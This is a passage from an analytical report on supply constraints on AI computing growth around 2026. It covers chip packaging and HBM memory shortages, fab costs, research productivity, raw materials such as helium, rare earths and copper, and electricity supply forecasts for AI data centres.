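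TSMC relieved that bottleneck fairly quickly. Its CoWoS capacity rose nearly fivefold, from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. Packaging lines don't need EUV machines, so they are easier to add than fabs. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) projects 100,000 a month by the end of 2026. Nvidia has booked more than half of 2026 output. TSMC also outsources some of the work and, according to Focus Taiwan, is developing a version of CoWoS that uses panels instead of wafers.

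Production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to expand. To make it, manufacturers etch vertical channels through dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, fill the channels with copper, grind the dies thin and bond 8 or 12 of them into a stack. SK Hynix and Micron supply about 80% of the world's HBM, and Samsung supplies the rest. All three had sold out for 2026. Samsung plans to raise its capacity by nearly 50% in 2026, to about 250,000 wafers a month, but IFP calculates that this adds only about 10% to the world's supply. SK Hynix and Micron are building new fabs that won't reach mass production before 2027. Makers can also run short of specialised tools. One company, Hanmi, supplies nearly all the machines that SK Hynix uses to bond its stacks.

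| Stage | Main suppliers | Capacity in 2026 | Planned growth | Time to add more | Share used by four AI chip designers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | about 65 a year | 30% in 2027; 30% or more in 2028 under study | 1–2 years | not applicable |
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC (about 90%) | 140,000–200,000 a month at 3 nm by year-end | four more 3 nm fabs by 2028; 2 nm up 70% a year to 2028 | 3–5 years for a new fab at full output | about 12% |
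| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | sold out; Samsung's target is 250,000 wafers a month | Samsung nearly 50% in 2026; new fabs at the others from 2027 | several years for a new fab | over 90% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | about 100,000 wafers a month by year-end | about 40% in 2026 | 1–2 years | over 90% |

The packaging share is an estimate for all of 2025. Epoch AI also gives a lower figure of 80–85% for the period after TSMC's expansion eased the shortage. AI companies already take most of the output of both packaging and HBM, so they can grow only about as fast as the suppliers do.

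When memory supply limits chip production, the world's total computing power depends on which chips manufacturers make. Nvidia's H200 needs six HBM stacks, and its newer B200 needs eight of the same kind. The memory for 100,000 H200s could instead go into 75,000 B200s, which IFP calculates would have 1.7 times the combined computing speed.

### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same factories. Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of standard memory, so shifting wafers to HBM removes about three gigabytes of standard memory for each gigabyte of HBM it adds. AI demand for memory has also grown faster than demand for computing speed. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year.

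Prices rose steeply as a result. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM makers' revenue was nearly $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Revenue per unit shipped was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier (4.69 / 1.04). TrendForce expected contract prices to rise another 10–15% for standard DRAM and 15–20% for flash storage in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

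Consumer electronics makers ran short of memory. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports TrendForce's findings that phone manufacturers cut production as memory became more expensive, and that suppliers kept moving capacity to servers. PC makers kept buying despite weak sales because they feared that their supply would shrink in 2027. IFP cites reports that Nvidia cancelled its new gaming graphics cards for 2026, the first year without one in nearly three decades, and that American PC companies approached the Chinese memory maker CXMT. Data centre operators couldn't get all the server memory they wanted either.

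AI buyers kept their supply but paid much more for it. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% (plausibly 60–67%) in late 2025, while the logic die stayed at 13–14%. Spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. These figures predate most of the 2026 price rise. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) puts the 2027 price of HBM4, the latest generation, at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. At those prices, the 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) in a chip such as Nvidia's B300 would cost $6,900 to $12,700.

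Expensive memory reduces the computing power that each dollar buys. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the big cloud companies' capital expenditure will grow 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it will rise from 47% to 68%. Their spending on everything else would then fall 9% in 2027 (1.5 × 0.32 / 0.53 = 0.91). The forecast may be too high, but even with a smaller shift, much of the growth in spending would pay for higher memory prices rather than more computing power.

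TrendForce expects DRAM prices to keep rising in 2027, but more slowly, by 5–10% in the first quarter and by 0–5% in each of the last two. Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI, explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that memory companies want to build more but lack clean rooms, the dust-free halls where fabs make chips. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines.

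Heim also points out that chipmakers have good reason to build less than AI companies ask for. A fab that runs well below capacity can ruin its owner, because most of its cost is spent before it produces its first wafer. TSMC has sent teams to American data centres to check that construction is on schedule and that the sites will have electricity. If suppliers doubt that demand will last, they will expand more slowly than is technically possible, and growth in computing will slow even if demand does last.

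### Rock's law

This caution is understandable given how much a chip factory costs. Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, holds that this cost doubles every four years. The cost of a new factory rose at close to that rate between 1966, when it was roughly $14 million, and the mid-1990s, when it was $1.5 billion. Costs rise because each generation of chips needs more precise machines and more processing steps, and because factories have grown larger.

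Fab costs have since risen more slowly than the law predicts. If they had doubled every four years, a fab would now cost more than $300 billion. TSMC is spending $65 billion on three fabs in Arizona, Focus Taiwan reports, or about $22 billion each before any public money. That implies costs have doubled roughly every eight years since the mid-1990s, without adjusting for inflation. Even this slower rise has been enough to drive out most competitors. About two dozen companies made leading-edge logic chips around 2000, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do now.

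TSMC's capital expenditure was $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. It first budgeted $52–56 billion for 2026, then raised this to $60–64 billion, about 50% more than it spent in 2025. That would pay for about three fabs at Arizona prices. In October, TSMC raised its forecast for sales growth to 44% but left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Analysts' forecasts of its capital expenditure in 2027 average $75 billion, with UBS's as high as $90 billion.

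TSMC can afford the rising cost of fabs for now. Its operating profit was 58.7% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and sales are growing almost as fast as investment. Rock's law would become a limit if sales stopped growing while each new generation of fabs still cost more. Construction time and the supply of machines now restrict TSMC more than money does.

### Does the cost per transistor still fall?

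Moore's law made computing cheaper because each generation put more transistors on a wafer without raising the wafer's cost by as much:

cost per transistor = cost of a wafer / (working chips per wafer × transistors per chip)

The cost per transistor fell steeply for decades, but it may have stopped falling. In data that Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, presented at an industry conference in 2023, it had been roughly flat since the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012. Newer processes need more steps and more expensive machines, and the memory cells inside logic chips have almost stopped shrinking. According to press reports, a TSMC wafer costs about $20,000 at 3 nanometres and $30,000 at 2 nanometres, while TSMC says the newer process fits only about 15% more transistors into the same area of a typical chip. On these figures, the cost per transistor would rise by about 30%. However,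 TSMC doesn't publish its prices, and part of the increase may be profit.

AI chips have become more cost-effective without cheaper transistors. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, a billion transistors cost about $220 in an A100 and $310 in an H100, yet a dollar spent on H100s bought about 50% more speed than a dollar spent on A100s. Nvidia got more speed from each transistor, partly through circuits for low-precision arithmetic. The logic die also makes up only 13% of an AI chip's component cost, so a 30% increase in its price would make the components only 4% more expensive, far less than the effect of the memory shortage. Flat transistor costs gradually slow gains in price-performance, and they will matter more as designers run out of ways to simplify the arithmetic.

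### More researchers for each doubling

Chipmakers also need ever more research to keep shrinking transistors. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth in transistor density with the research behind it. They took the research spending of Intel and more than two dozen other chip and equipment companies and divided it by the wages of skilled workers, which gives an effective number of researchers. Their measure of productivity is

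research productivity = growth rate of transistor density / effective number of researchers

Between 1971 and 2014, chip density grew about 35% a year, doubling every two years, while the effective number of researchers needed for each doubling rose 18-fold. To keep the same pace, the industry had to increase its research effort by about 7% a year (ln 18 / 43), doubling it every ten years.

Percentages are the relevant measure of exponential growth, since adding a constant number of transistors each year would mean a falling growth rate. Some critics object to measuring progress this way because each researcher now adds far more transistors than before. Doubling the transistor count meant adding about 2,300 transistors to Intel's first processor in 1971 and billions to a large chip in 2014.

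The count of researchers is more open to doubt. Chip companies' research budgets also pay for circuit design, software and new products that have little to do with density, and these activities have probably grown. Rival companies often solve the same problem separately, which looks like lower productivity even if the problem is no harder. Bloom and his co-authors tried several ways of counting companies and research spending. Productivity fell in every version, but the size of the decline varied a lot, so the factor of 18 is less certain than the decline itself.

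The trend has probably worsened since 2014. Nvidia took about four years, from the A100 to the B200, to double the number of transistors on each piece of silicon in its flagship chips. That is twice as long as a doubling took in the period Bloom and his colleagues studied.

AI could supply some of the extra research. Engineers already use it to arrange circuits, write and check hardware code, and correct the patterns that lithography machines print. Google has used its machine-learning system AlphaChip to lay out parts of several generations of its TPUs, although researchers at the University of California, San Diego, disputed whether it did better than existing methods. If AI did half of the research at negligible cost, the same number of people could do twice as much research. On the trend Bloom and his co-authors found, that would offset about ten years of falling productivity. To keep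 offsetting the decline, AI would have to raise research effort by about 7% every year, which seems achievable given how fast AI is improving.

Research on manufacturing also depends on physical experiments, which AI can't speed up as easily. A test wafer takes months to pass through a fab, and a new lithography machine takes years to develop. TSMC plans to start mass production of its next major process, A14, in 2028 and to adopt ASML's more precise "high-NA" EUV machines in 2030. A fundamentally new process that AI helped invent today probably wouldn't reach mass production until the 2030s. Better chip designs could arrive within a few years, because existing fabs can make them.

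## Could raw materials run short?

Chip factories and data centres also need metals, gases, minerals and water. A material can run short because the Earth holds too little of it, because companies have built too few mines or refineries, or because a government blocks exports. Only exhausted deposits would limit computing permanently. Companies can build a refinery within a few years, and an embargo stops causing a shortage once buyers find another source.

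AI chips contain very little material. A silicon wafer weighs about 128 grams, so the roughly 400,000 advanced wafers that the four largest AI chip designers used in 2025 weighed about 50 tonnes. Data centres and their power supply need far more material, mostly copper.

Most of the supply figures in the table come from the mineral summaries the US Geological Survey published in February (USGS, 2026). The data-centre shares are forecasts by the International Energy Agency (IEA), reported in The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*. They compare data centres' demand in 2030 with total demand in 2024.

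| Material | Main use in computing | World supply per year | Share for chips or data centres | Main suppliers | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | cools wafers | 190 million m³ | 17% of US use, including fibre optics and controlled atmospheres | US 43%, Qatar 33% | none affordable; recycling |
| Neon | fills the lasers of DUV machines | 800 million litres | 32% of US use | US 14%, others not listed | recycling |
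| High-purity quartz | crucibles for melting silicon | about 100,000 tonnes in the US; world total unknown | unknown | two US producers | synthetic quartz, at a much higher price |
| Gallium | power electronics, lasers | 900 tonnes | data centres 11% | China 99% | silicon or indium phosphide in some uses |
| Germanium | optical fibre, some transistors | no reliable figure | unknown | China | silicon or gallium arsenide in some uses |
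| Rare earths | magnets, coatings, optical amplifiers | 390,000 tonnes | data centres 3% | China 69% of mining | usually less effective |
| Copper | wiring and power equipment | 23 million tonnes mined | data centres 2% | Chile 23%, Congo 14% | aluminium in cables |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | keeps chip packages flat | no public figure | unknown | Nittobo, Taiwan Glass | glass substrates, in development |
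| Fresh water | rinses wafers, cools servers | about 4 trillion m³ withdrawn | well under 1% | local | recycling, seawater, dry cooling |

### Deposits in the ground

Known deposits would last a long time at present rates of use. *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin 2026) lists about 40 billion cubic metres of identified helium, enough for 210 years. According to *Gallium* (Schnebele 2026), the world's bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains over a million tonnes of gallium. This equals more than 1,000 years of output, although refiners could recover only part of it. Neon is extracted from the air and eventually returns there.

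Copper has the shortest apparent lifetime. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) puts reserves at 980 million tonnes, or 43 years of mining. But reserves include only ore that companies can mine profitably now. Identified resources are 1.5 billion tonnes, and geologists estimate that another 3.5 billion remain undiscovered.

High-purity quartz comes from very few places. Silicon producers need it for the crucibles in which they melt silicon, because impurities in the quartz would contaminate the silicon. The investor newsletter Konvoy estimates that two mines near Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply 70–90% of the world market. Hurricane Helene stopped both for a few weeks in 2024. China has since announced reserves of 35 million tonnes, but Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, reports a purity of at most 99.998% in early tests, compared with more than 99.999% at Spruce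 Pine. Synthetic quartz costs about $200 a kilogram, compared with about $12 for the best natural quartz. A long closure at Spruce Pine would therefore be expensive, but producers could still make silicon.

### Glass cloth for chip packages

Too little factory capacity can cause a shortage even when the raw material is plentiful, as with glass cloth. An AI chip sits on a substrate, a small circuit board with a core of resin and glass cloth. When the package heats up, ordinary board material expands more than silicon does, which can bend the package and break its connections. Manufacturers prevent this by making the cloth from a glass that expands very little. The best-known version is T-glass from the Japanese company Nittobo.

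Larger AI chip packages need more high-end fibreglass cloth. *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) reports that neither of the two largest suppliers, Nittobo and Taiwan Glass, has enough capacity. *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求* (Digitimes, 2026) explains that new suppliers must master the glass recipe, draw and weave very thin fibres, and then pass customers' tests.

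Nittobo plans to spend another ¥20 billion (about $127 million) and raise capacity to 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029, according to *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026). That is growth of 38% a year. If computing speed per square centimetre of substrate also rose 30% a year, new AI compute could grow 1.38 × 1.3 = 1.8-fold a year, well below the present 2.5-fold. Other suppliers would have to provide the difference, or AI companies would have to take cloth from phone makers. Solid glass substrates could eventually replace the cloth, and Yu (2026) reports in *JNTC-TOPPAN glass substrate push signals AI packaging supply-chain shift* that they are getting closer to commercial use.

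This shortage can reduce the world's total computing power for a few years, but ending it would take little money. Nittobo's extra investment is less than 1% of the cost of one advanced chip factory.

### The helium shortage of 2026

Helium carries heat away from wafers better than other inert gases do. Early in 2026, war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for Qatar's exports, and cut off about 30% of the world's helium supply. The shortage was still going on in November, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

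Taiwan was especially exposed. It bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) found from customs data that all three were buying helium mainly from the United States by July. China temporarily banned helium exports that month to protect its own users, but it produces less than 2% of the world's helium.

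There is no sign that the helium shortage has reduced chip output. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace she hadn't heard of any plant closing. SK Hynix said early in the crisis that it had enough stock and several suppliers. Polar Semiconductor, a smaller American manufacturer, said one of its three suppliers was rationing helium.

Chipmakers can outbid most other users of helium. If the 17% share in the table held worldwide, chipmaking and the uses grouped with it would need 32 million cubic metres a year, a quarter of the supply that remains without Qatar. At the 2025 base price of $12 per cubic metre, that would cost about $390 million. A tenfold price increase would add $3.5 billion, compared with industry sales of about $1 trillion. Asian factories may depend on helium more than the American figures suggest, but the cost would still be small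 relative to sales.

Replacing helium itself would be much harder. Moses Chan, a physicist at Penn State University, told Marketplace that neon might cost 10,000 times as much as helium. USGS expects helium production capacity to stay about the same until 2029, so chipmakers will have to recycle more helium or take it from other users as they expand.

### China's export restrictions

China has restricted materials that chipmakers need. It can do this because it refines most of the world's supply, even of materials that are common in other countries. Gallium and germanium are both by-products, gallium of aluminium and zinc production and germanium of zinc and coal production. The IEA explains that price has little effect on the supply of by-products, because no company opens an aluminium refinery just to get a little gallium.

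| Date | Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | export licences for gallium and germanium | in force |
| December 2024 | ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| April 2025 | export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and yttrium | in force, with general licences for some exporters |
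| October 2025 | controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products with Chinese rare earths | suspended in November 2025 for a year, then for two more months |

China last extended its suspensions of export controls in November 2026, both for rare earths (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026) and for gallium and germanium (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). Because the suspensions are so short, buyers have good reason to keep building up stocks.

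American companies could still get gallium despite the ban. It was in force for most of 2025, yet Schnebele estimates that US imports of the metal more than doubled that year to 25 tonnes, while consumption was 19 tonnes. In the preceding years, China had directly supplied only 18% of US gallium imports. Most came through countries such as Canada, Japan and Germany, which produce little or no new gallium. The average import price rose from $439 to $580 a kilogram, but even at the higher price, a year's consumption cost only about $11 million.

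Germanium became scarcer. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) reports that US imports of the metal fell by 67% in 2025, to 7 tonnes, but imports of germanium dioxide rose to 17 tonnes. The total germanium in both fell by a quarter, from 32 tonnes to 24. The metal's average price in Europe rose from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025.

The rare-earth controls did more damage, at first mainly to carmakers. Some had to cut production or close factories temporarily in spring 2025 because they couldn't get magnets, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). Sanderson (2026) found that British companies suffered delays but not a complete loss of supply.

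Chipmaking depends on yttrium. Equipment makers coat parts of their machines with yttrium oxide to protect them from the plasma that etches wafers. Yttrium's price had risen 69-fold by February 2026, and two suppliers to American aerospace and chip companies were turning away some customers, according to Reuters' *Yttrium Prices Jump 69-Fold As US Aerospace, Semiconductor Firms Suffer Shortage* (2026). Richard Thurston, the head of Great Lakes Semiconductor, told Reuters that a shortage would slow production and raise costs but probably not shut factories immediately.

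Supply has fallen more steeply in Japan, which makes much of the world's chip equipment. In February 2026 China also banned dual-use exports to 20 Japanese companies, Rhodium Group reports. Japan imported 74% less yttrium and 82% less dysprosium in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2024. But TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026) describes no major disruption to equipment production by August. Many Japanese companies were using up their stocks, so the lack of disruption is weak evidence about what a longer embargo would do.

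So far, the controls have raised costs without visibly reducing the output of AI chips. A complete embargo could reduce the world total, because nearly all advanced chips come from factories outside China and Chinese factories couldn't make up the shortfall.

### Stockpiles and new suppliers

Replacing Chinese supply could take years. New rare-earth mines outside China and Myanmar take about eight years on average to develop, according to the IEA, and few countries can refine the ore. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* finds that refineries outside the dominant supplier country cost 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. Investors also risk losing their money if China lifts its restrictions and prices fall.

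Gallium would be easier to replace. Schnebele estimates that idle plants in countries including Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan could still produce about 100 tonnes a year, five times American consumption. Restarting them would take less time than opening a mine, but someone would have to guarantee a high enough price.

Stockpiles can cover part of the delay. The IEA puts the net cost of stockpiling 11 high-risk materials at less than $900 million a year for all countries other than the dominant supplier. That is less than 0.1% of annual spending on AI. A six-month stock would give equipment makers time to recycle material, test other coatings and find small suppliers, but it would not last the eight years needed to open a mine.

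A determined embargo could therefore hold back chipmaking for several years after stocks ran out. It is unlikely to impose a lasting limit, because chipmakers use small amounts of these materials and can pay many times the normal price. Growing demand from AI would also make new mines and refineries more profitable.

### Water

Water shortages are local. TSMC uses about 100 million cubic metres of water a year, mostly in Taiwan. During Taiwan's severe drought of 2021, the government stopped irrigating some farmland, TSMC brought in water by truck, and its factories kept running.

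Making a wafer takes roughly 5 to 10 cubic metres of water. Desalinating seawater costs about a dollar per cubic metre, so even a factory that desalinated all its water would spend only up to about $10 per wafer, while a 3-nanometre wafer sells for about $20,000.

Data centres use water mainly for cooling. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, or about 0.015% of the country's water withdrawals. The power plants that supplied them consumed about 12 times as much. In dry places, operators can cool servers with sealed water loops and outside air, which evaporate very little water but usually need more electricity. The water supply can therefore determine where companies build, but it has little effect on how much computing power the world can have.

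### Copper for power

Copper is the material most likely to hold back computing for longer than a few years. The IEA forecasts that data centres will need 512,000 tonnes of it in 2030, about 10,000 times the weight of the advanced wafers that AI chip designers used in 2025. New power lines and power stations will need additional copper.

AI companies could afford to outbid other buyers. 512,000 tonnes of copper would cost about $5 billion at the average London price in 2025, $4.40 a pound. Copper makes up 10–15% of the price of transformers and power cables, according to the IEA, so doubling the copper price would raise their prices by 10–15%.

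Copper mines may struggle to supply everyone, though. The IEA expects existing and planned mines to fall 25% short of demand in 2035, down from the 30% it forecast a year earlier. The war with Iran has worsened supply in the short term. Some mines dissolve copper from ore with sulphuric acid made from sulphur, and half of the world's seaborne sulphur trade passes through the Strait of Hormuz. China also restricted its acid exports in May 2026. *Acid test* reports that mines producing more than a seventh of the world's mined copper now depend on this disrupted acid market.

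Higher copper prices would encourage recycling and the use of aluminium instead, so the forecast gap doesn't mean that a quarter of buyers will get no copper. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current with the same losses, but it weighs only half as much, so aluminium suits power lines better than cramped server racks.

Exponential growth would eventually overwhelm these adjustments. Suppose data centres use 512,000 tonnes of copper in 2030, as the IEA forecasts, and their demand then grows 1.8-fold a year, as fast as AI's power use on present trends. Their demand would equal present mine output of 23 million tonnes after ln(23 / 0.512) / ln 1.8 = 6.5 years, in about 2036. They would use up today's reserves by about 2042, so mining capacity would run short well before the deposits did. If the IEA's forecast is only half the true figure,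 both dates would come about a year earlier. Electricity would probably limit growth first, because AI's needs would match the world's present generation by about 2034.

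## Will electricity run out first?

Electricity supply grows far more slowly than AI's demand for it. On present trends in computing and chip efficiency, AI's power use grows 1.8-fold a year, doubling every 14 months. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts that the world's total electricity use will rise by 3.6% in 2026.

### When demand would outgrow supply

Epoch AI calculated its figure of about 30 gigawatts (GW) for late 2025 by multiplying the number of AI chips of each type sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. If the United States has the same share of this capacity as it has of AI compute, 72%, American AI needs about 22 GW.

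The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to IEA figures in Changemakr Asia, which is an average of about 3,300 GW. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimate that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Total American use was therefore about 4,100 TWh, an average of 470 GW. AI's demand would grow from D to L gigawatts in ln(L/D) / ln 1.8 years:

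| | Average electricity use | AI needs a tenth of it | AI needs all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 470 GW | spring 2027 | spring 2031 |
| World | about 3,300 GW | early 2030 | early 2034 |

These dates assume that every chip runs at full power. Data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. At that level, each date would be about seven months later. If the world's electricity supply grew 3.8% a year, the last date would be another half a year later.

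Growth would become hard to sustain well before AI needed all the world's electricity. On this path, AI's demand would rise by 24 GW in 2026, 42 GW in 2027, 75 GW in 2028 and 134 GW in 2029. The IEA forecasts that the world's electricity use will grow by 3.6% in 2026, or about 118 GW, which also has to cover new factories, air conditioners and electric cars. By about 2029 or 2030, AI alone would need more new electricity each year than the whole world now adds.

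### The largest sites

Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW. In September 2026, when the database had 86 sites, it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. If that share is still about the same, the world total is roughly 46 GW, close to the 50 GW that 1.8-fold growth from 2025 would give.

The computing hardware alone at the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, can draw 1,246 megawatts (MW). An Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic has 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

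Epoch AI found that the record for one site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. Dividing the second growth rate by the first gives a 43% annual gain in computing per unit of power, close to the 40% measured for individual chips.

The power capacity of the largest data center may grow more slowly from here. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Continued doubling every ten months would require about 4,000 MW by then. A company could still start a bigger site in time, since the fastest builders expect to reach 1,000 MW within a year of starting construction.

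### Forecasts for 2030

Forecasts for 2030 range widely, but those in the table all imply much slower growth than 1.8-fold a year.

American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030, according to Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Quartz (2026) also reports a forecast of American data centres' grid power by 451 Research, a market research firm. China Daily (2026) reports an industry forecast that data centres in China will nearly quadruple their electricity consumption by 2030. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* expects electricity use to double across the world's data centres and triple in those built for AI.

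| Forecast | What it covers | Starting level | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrovsky | AI data centres, US | about 22 GW (end of 2025) | 100 GW | 36% |
| IEA | all data centres, world | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh | 14% |
| IEA | AI-focused data centres, world | not given | three times 2025 | 25% |
| Smith and colleagues | all data centres, US | 192 TWh (2024) | 649 TWh (521–843) | 22% |
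| 451 Research, in Quartz | data centres' grid power, US | 75.8 GW (2026) | 134.4 GW | 15% |
| China Daily | all data centres, China | about 200 TWh | 774 TWh | about 30% |

Some of the disagreement comes from the units. Terawatt-hours measure the energy used over a year, while gigawatts of capacity measure the most power a site may draw. Smith and colleagues' 649 TWh is an average of 74 GW, but they calculate that data centres would need 148 GW of grid connections, because operators use only about half the capacity they reserve. The 148 GW figure is close to 451 Research's forecast.

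The forecasters also start from different data. Smith and colleagues and the IEA count shipments of servers and chips, then estimate how much power each machine draws. Mytton explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that EPRI, a research institute for the American power industry, starts from construction projects and assumes that some will fail. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* forecasts that data centres will use 9–17% of American electricity in 2030, up from 4–5% now. That range is 60% higher than in EPRI's previous forecast, mainly because companies have announced so many projects.

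Announcements are a poor guide to consumption, however. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build half of the proposed sites above 100 MW, and that only half of those built will reach their planned capacity. Developers may apply in several places for a single data centre. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres would need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the engineering institution IET.

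Small changes in assumptions can also shift forecasts of electricity use. Smith and colleagues assume that servers running AI models for users draw 20% of their rated power when idle and do 20% of the work they could. Raising both figures to 30% adds 133 TWh to their forecast for 2030. Shortening the assumed life of AI chips from five years to four removes 59 TWh.

Even present consumption is uncertain. Canary Media reports that the Energy Institute, an industry body, estimates that American data centres used 313 TWh in 2025. That is 63% more than Smith and colleagues' figure for 2024. The forecasts also contradict each other. The forecast of 774 TWh for China and Smith and colleagues' forecast of 649 TWh for America add up to 1,423 TWh, far more than the 950 TWh the IEA expects for the whole world.

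If AI's electricity use grows 25% a year, as the IEA expects, and efficiency improves 40% a year, AI compute can grow only 1.25 × 1.4 = 1.75-fold a year. Ostrovsky's 100 GW would allow about 1.9-fold growth. The IEA's forecast already includes shortages of chips and grid equipment, so part of the slowdown it predicts has causes other than electricity. The forecast is also much slower than recent growth. The IEA's own satellite tracking shows that the capacity of AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, equivalent to doubling every year.

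### Why new power arrives slowly

The world has enough fuel and sunlight to generate far more electricity, but a data centre needs a large and steady supply at one place, within the year or two that construction takes. The power stations, the high-voltage lines and the transformers that lower the voltage must all have spare capacity in the hours when other customers use the most electricity. Before connecting a large new customer or power station, the grid operator studies whether any line would overload. Applicants wait in a queue for that study and for any upgrades needed to prevent an overload.

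| Step | Typical time | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centre, from start of construction to 1 GW | 1–3.6 years | sites tracked in late 2025 |
| Large power transformer, from order to delivery | about 2.5 years | mid-2025 |
| Large gas turbine, from order to delivery | about 4 years or more | late 2025 |
| New American power station, from grid application to operation | about 5 years | stations completed in 2023 |
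| Long transmission line | about 10 years, sometimes longer | recent American projects |

The data-centre times come from Epoch AI. Waits for equipment have probably lengthened in 2026, since the IEA reports that orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025 and that bottlenecks across energy supply chains have tightened. Like chipmakers, turbine and transformer manufacturers are wary of building too many factories.

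The shortage is worst where data centres cluster. They already use about a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and EPRI expects their share to reach 41–59% by 2030, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States, pays power stations to be available in future years. In 2025 it could not buy enough capacity to meet projected demand, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*.

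Two think tanks treat electricity supply as a problem of time. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published by CSIS in Washington, calls electricity the tightest constraint on American computing and judges power sources by "speed-to-power", or how soon they can supply a data centre. The National Center for Energy Analytics argues that the United States could build enough gas wells, pipelines and power stations, and that the main obstacles are institutions and regulations.

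### Gas, solar and nuclear power

Companies can avoid the queue by generating electricity on site. xAI, now SpaceXAI, brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days with gas turbines, though the turbines polluted nearby neighbourhoods in Memphis. About a third of planned American data centres would generate electricity on site, mostly from gas, according to research by Cleanview in E&E News.

On-site gas needs extra turbines, which is a drawback when turbines are scarce. A grid shares its reserves among many customers, but an isolated data centre needs its own spares for breakdowns and sudden changes in load. The IEA calculates that such a site needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses. Only about a fifth of these American projects had begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15–27 GW worldwide by 2030, at most a third of the increase in Ostrovsky's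 figure for the United States.

Solar farms are faster to build. According to Works in Progress, peak solar output on the Texas grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, or 53% a year. But all the panels produce at the same time of day. In 2020, electricity at 1 p.m. was worth 93% as much as in the most expensive hour, and by 2025 only 39%.

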